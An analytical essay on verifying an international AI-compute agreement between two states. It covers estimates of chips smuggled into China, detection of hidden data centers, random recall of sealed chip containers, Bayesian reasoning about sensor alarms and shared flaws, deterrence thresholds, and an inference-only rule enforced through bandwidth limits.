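Epoch used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. One started from public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sold. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is only moderately reassuring because both estimates relied on some of the same news reports. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and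 assumed between 10 and 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is close to the assumed error of 50,000. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. With a registry, inspectors could look for such gaps by comparing the number of chips delivered with the number present.

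Trade records can reveal larger gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records. Noticing that chips are missing seems to be much easier than finding them.

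A treaty would make tracking chips easier in some ways, because both governments would open their factory and customs records. But A's government might be hiding chips, and it would control the customs officers who wrote those records.

### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites are best at detecting large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive external features. An automated satellite-image classifier found every known data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four below that size.

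These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the public research reviewed.

People may notice undeclared hardware that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. Inspectors could interview such workers, show them their employer's declarations and offer rewards for reporting violations. A's military could respond by using a small, carefully vetted team. A will also need fewer people as AI takes over more engineering work.

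Baker and colleagues describe a technical alternative in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a signed license. Undeclared chips would receive no licenses and soon become useless. This would work with the containers because A's gateway could deliver the licenses without revealing a location. But B could then disable A's military computers by withholding licenses. To prevent this, A could issue the licenses itself, using a few known chips whose traffic B monitors. B would see how many chips A had licensed but could not block any of the licenses. Older chips without the lock would be unaffected, and A might find a way to remove the lock from newer ones.

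### Do secret sites make undeclared ones harder to recognize?

Suppose an informant tells B about a container with 72 chips in a forest. If the agreement required A to list every site, an unlisted site would itself be a violation. Under the container scheme, A can reply that the container is one of its 200 declared ones, and B has no list of locations to check this claim against.

B could ask A to let inspectors visit the container and watch its monitoring device answer a fresh challenge. A would lose little secrecy, because B already knows about the site. But A could replace an undeclared container with a declared one before the inspectors arrived, so B would have to watch the site continuously until then.

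Secrecy would also give A a legitimate reason to refuse inspections of military bases, since any base might contain a declared container. The guards, shielding and dummy network traffic that protect the declared containers could protect undeclared ones too.

This problem mainly affects small sites. A could not pass off a hall using 10 megawatts as a container with 72 chips. The scheme therefore adds ambiguity mostly at sites so small that B would struggle to find undeclared hardware there anyway.

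The scheme might reduce the number of undeclared chips. If A had to reveal every location, it might reject the agreement or leave its military chips off the list. For B, 14,400 monitored chips at secret locations are better than 14,400 unmonitored ones. Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing locations, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If A could accept revealing the locations of most of its chips, the agreement could allow only a small number of secret containers, which would make them a less convincing excuse.

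### Recalling containers at random

B can check the declared containers by recalling some of them for inspection. A must not be able to predict which ones, so the two states could generate the random choice together.

Assume that A has altered 10 of its 200 containers and that an inspection always reveals an alteration. If B recalls *n* containers, the probability that it misses all 10 is

C(190, *n*) / C(200, *n*),

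where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 50 recalls, the chance of missing all of them is 5.2 percent. With 51, it falls to 4.9 percent, so B needs 51 recalls to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

If A has altered only one container, B must recall 190 of the 200 for the same 95% assurance, because the chance that *n* recalled containers include the altered one is *n*/200.

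Inspections can also miss alterations. If each inspection of an altered container has an independent 80 percent chance of revealing the alteration, B needs 64 recalls to catch at least one of 10 altered containers with 95 percent probability. If only one container is altered, even recalling all 200 gives B only an 80 percent chance of finding it. Inspecting the containers again would help if the first inspectors were careless, but probably not if their instruments could not detect the alteration.

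Recalling 51 containers at once would take a quarter of the fleet out of service. B could instead recall one at random each week. It would have to keep inspected containers in the draw, because otherwise A would know which ones it could safely alter. If 10 containers were altered, B would have a 5 percent chance each week of picking an altered one, and would need 59 weeks to reach a 95 percent chance of picking at least one.

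Ten containers hold 720 chips, which could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks if A linked them efficiently. By then B would have made two draws, with only about a 10 percent chance of choosing an altered container. Later inspections might still reveal the alteration, but A would already have the model.

A would also have time to hide an alteration between the draw and the container's arrival, so tampering has to leave marks that A cannot repair. After the inspection, B could try to follow each container back to its hiding place, so more frequent recalls would give B better evidence about tampering but make it harder for A to keep its locations secret.

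### What three silent alarms prove

Between recalls, B relies on the monitoring streams. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A has tampered with some of the containers. Suppose also that three channels, such as radio sensors, wall meshes and accelerometers, each have a 20 percent chance of missing the tampering, and that they fail independently and never give false alarms.

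If A has tampered, the probability that all three stay silent is 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.008. If A has not tampered, they are certain to stay silent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of tampering after no alarm is

(0.05 × 0.008) / (0.05 × 0.008 + 0.95) ≈ 0.0004,

or about 0.04 percent. Three mediocre channels have reduced B's doubt by a factor of more than 100.

Real sensors give false alarms. If each channel has a 10 percent chance of one during the period in question, silence from all three still lowers B's doubt to about 0.06 percent. If exactly one channel raises an alarm, B's doubt falls to about 2 percent, because the silence of the other two outweighs the alarm. Two alarms raise it to about 43 percent, and three raise it to about 96 percent.

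B therefore needs different responses to different findings. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In serious cases, B could demand that A pause some or all of its computing, or impose a partial penalty. After one alarm, B might ask A for an explanation and the stored sensor readings. A second alarm would give B good reason to recall the container immediately.

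### When one flaw defeats every channel

The figure of 0.04 percent depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. Parallel sensors may share a chip supplier or a blind spot. Assume that there is a 10 percent chance that one flaw lets A defeat all three, and that they otherwise fail independently as before, again without false alarms. If A has tampered, the probability of silence is now

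0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072.

B's remaining doubt is (0.05 × 0.1072) / (0.05 × 0.1072 + 0.95), or about 0.6 percent. That is 13 times as high as with independent channels, and adding more channels barely reduces it:

| Number of silent channels | Doubt if failures are independent | Doubt with a 10 percent chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 1.45% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.71% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.56% |
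| 4 | 0.01% | 0.53% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.52% |

Halving the chance of a common flaw to 5 percent would lower the doubt with three channels from 0.56 to 0.30 percent. B would therefore gain much more by paying experts to look for shared weaknesses than by installing a fourth sensor.

Random recall can help because inspectors who take a container apart may find what every sensor missed. Suppose any tampering would affect 10 containers, and B recalls 51 at random and finds nothing wrong. If inspections always reveal an alteration, B's doubt falls from 0.56 percent to about 0.03 percent. This works only if the flaw that hid the tampering from the sensors does not also hide it from the inspectors.

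Even these calculations may be too optimistic, because they assume that A is equally likely to tamper whether or not it has found a common flaw. A careful state would look for one first and tamper only if it found one. The sensors would then stay silent whether or not A had tampered, so B's doubt would remain at 5 percent.

### Doubts that more data cannot reduce

B can reduce some of its doubts by collecting more data from the containers, but other doubts would remain however much it collected:

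| Source of doubt | Effect of more data from the containers | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor missed a break-in by chance | Each independent channel reduces the doubt | Random recalls |
| All the sensors share a flaw | Very little | Attack tests, different designs, inspections |
| A has a copy of a signing key | None, because the answers look the same | Creating keys inside the sealed container, replacing them at inspections |
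| A has undeclared chips | None | Factory records, inspections of other sites, informants, intelligence |

Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A has 50,000 undeclared chips and a 0.56 percent chance that A has tampered with the containers. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9944, or about 5.5 percent. Making the containers impossible to tamper with would reduce this only to 5 percent, while halving the chance B assigns to undeclared chips would reduce it to about 3 percent.

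A could also combine several small violations. Baker and colleagues mention using some unaccounted capacity in declared data centers together with some undeclared clusters. They suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each category at half the threshold for the whole agreement.

### How certain does B need to be?

No verification system can give B complete certainty. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence as a level a Verifier might consider sufficient. B's 5.5 percent doubt would meet that standard, but whether that is enough for B depends on what A could do with undeclared hardware. A 5 percent chance that A has one secret container is much less serious than a 5 percent chance that A has enough secret chips to overtake B.

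B could also ask what chance of detection would deter A. Suppose A gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if B catches it. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating has a negative expected value when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If A would lose four times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Recalling 51 of 200 containers gives B a 25.5 percent chance of finding a single altered one, so B would not need to recall 190. But if A expected a decisive military advantage worth four times the penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80 percent. A might also act on its own optimistic estimate of *p*.

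The risk from hidden chips also depends on how long they would take to yield an advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese system that would put nearly all AI chips in data centers open to the other side's inspectors. The group estimates that the two states could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It accepts that China might hide the other 1.5 percent, because it calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the agreement would have to achieve its purpose before then.

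This is a sensible way to think about doubt, but the estimate of a decade is uncertain. Today, 1.5 percent of the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents would be 300,000, about 20 times the computing power of the example fleet if its chips were H100s. Better algorithms could also shorten the time a hidden project needs, and an agreement that tolerates hidden chips would have to revise its limits as algorithms improved.

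### Letting containers run models but not develop them

The states could also choose rules that are easier to verify. Baker and colleagues note that a limit on how many chips a state owns requires no monitoring of what the chips do, but depends entirely on finding undeclared hardware. To verify a rule against certain kinds of AI development, B would need to know how much computing A uses for development, but not every detail of A's other work.

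The inference-only rule uses this advantage because A would develop its models at known sites, where B could have inspectors and guards. B could then tolerate more doubt about the containers, because an altered container could contribute less to developing a new model.

MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that B would still have to check a claim that chips are doing only inference, since most chips that run models can also train them. Some newer chips specialize in inference, but a determined state might be able to use them for training. The post recommends chips explicitly designed so that they can't train models.

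Until such chips exist, limiting the traffic between containers could make large-scale training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for sending text but not for constantly exchanging updates during training. A container with 72 chips is already such a group, and the sealed network module could enforce the limit.

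Suppose A wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters across many containers. After each training step, each container must send a two-byte update for every parameter, which is 200 gigabytes. With the output per chip assumed earlier, a container with 72 chips needs about 230 megabits per second for its legitimate work. At that speed, sending one update would take nearly two hours, and training usually requires many thousands of steps. If the limit allowed only the tokens themselves, at 17 bits each, one update would take more than a week.

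These figures assume that A sends complete updates. Compressing them or sending them less often would weaken the limit, and a hidden cable would bypass it. A could also train within a single container, where the connections are fast. Its 72 chips would need about 139 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would give other checks a chance to detect the run. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, one draft treaty sets a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of an existing model. A single container could reach that in about two weeks.

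Baker and colleagues also warn that a powerful model might be dangerous even if a state runs it on only a small number of chips. The inference-only rule would therefore work best if B mainly feared that A would develop more capable models, and less well if B feared how A might use its existing ones.

The rule would not remove the need to look for undeclared chips. If A trained a forbidden model on 50,000 of them, it could run the model on the same chips without using the containers.
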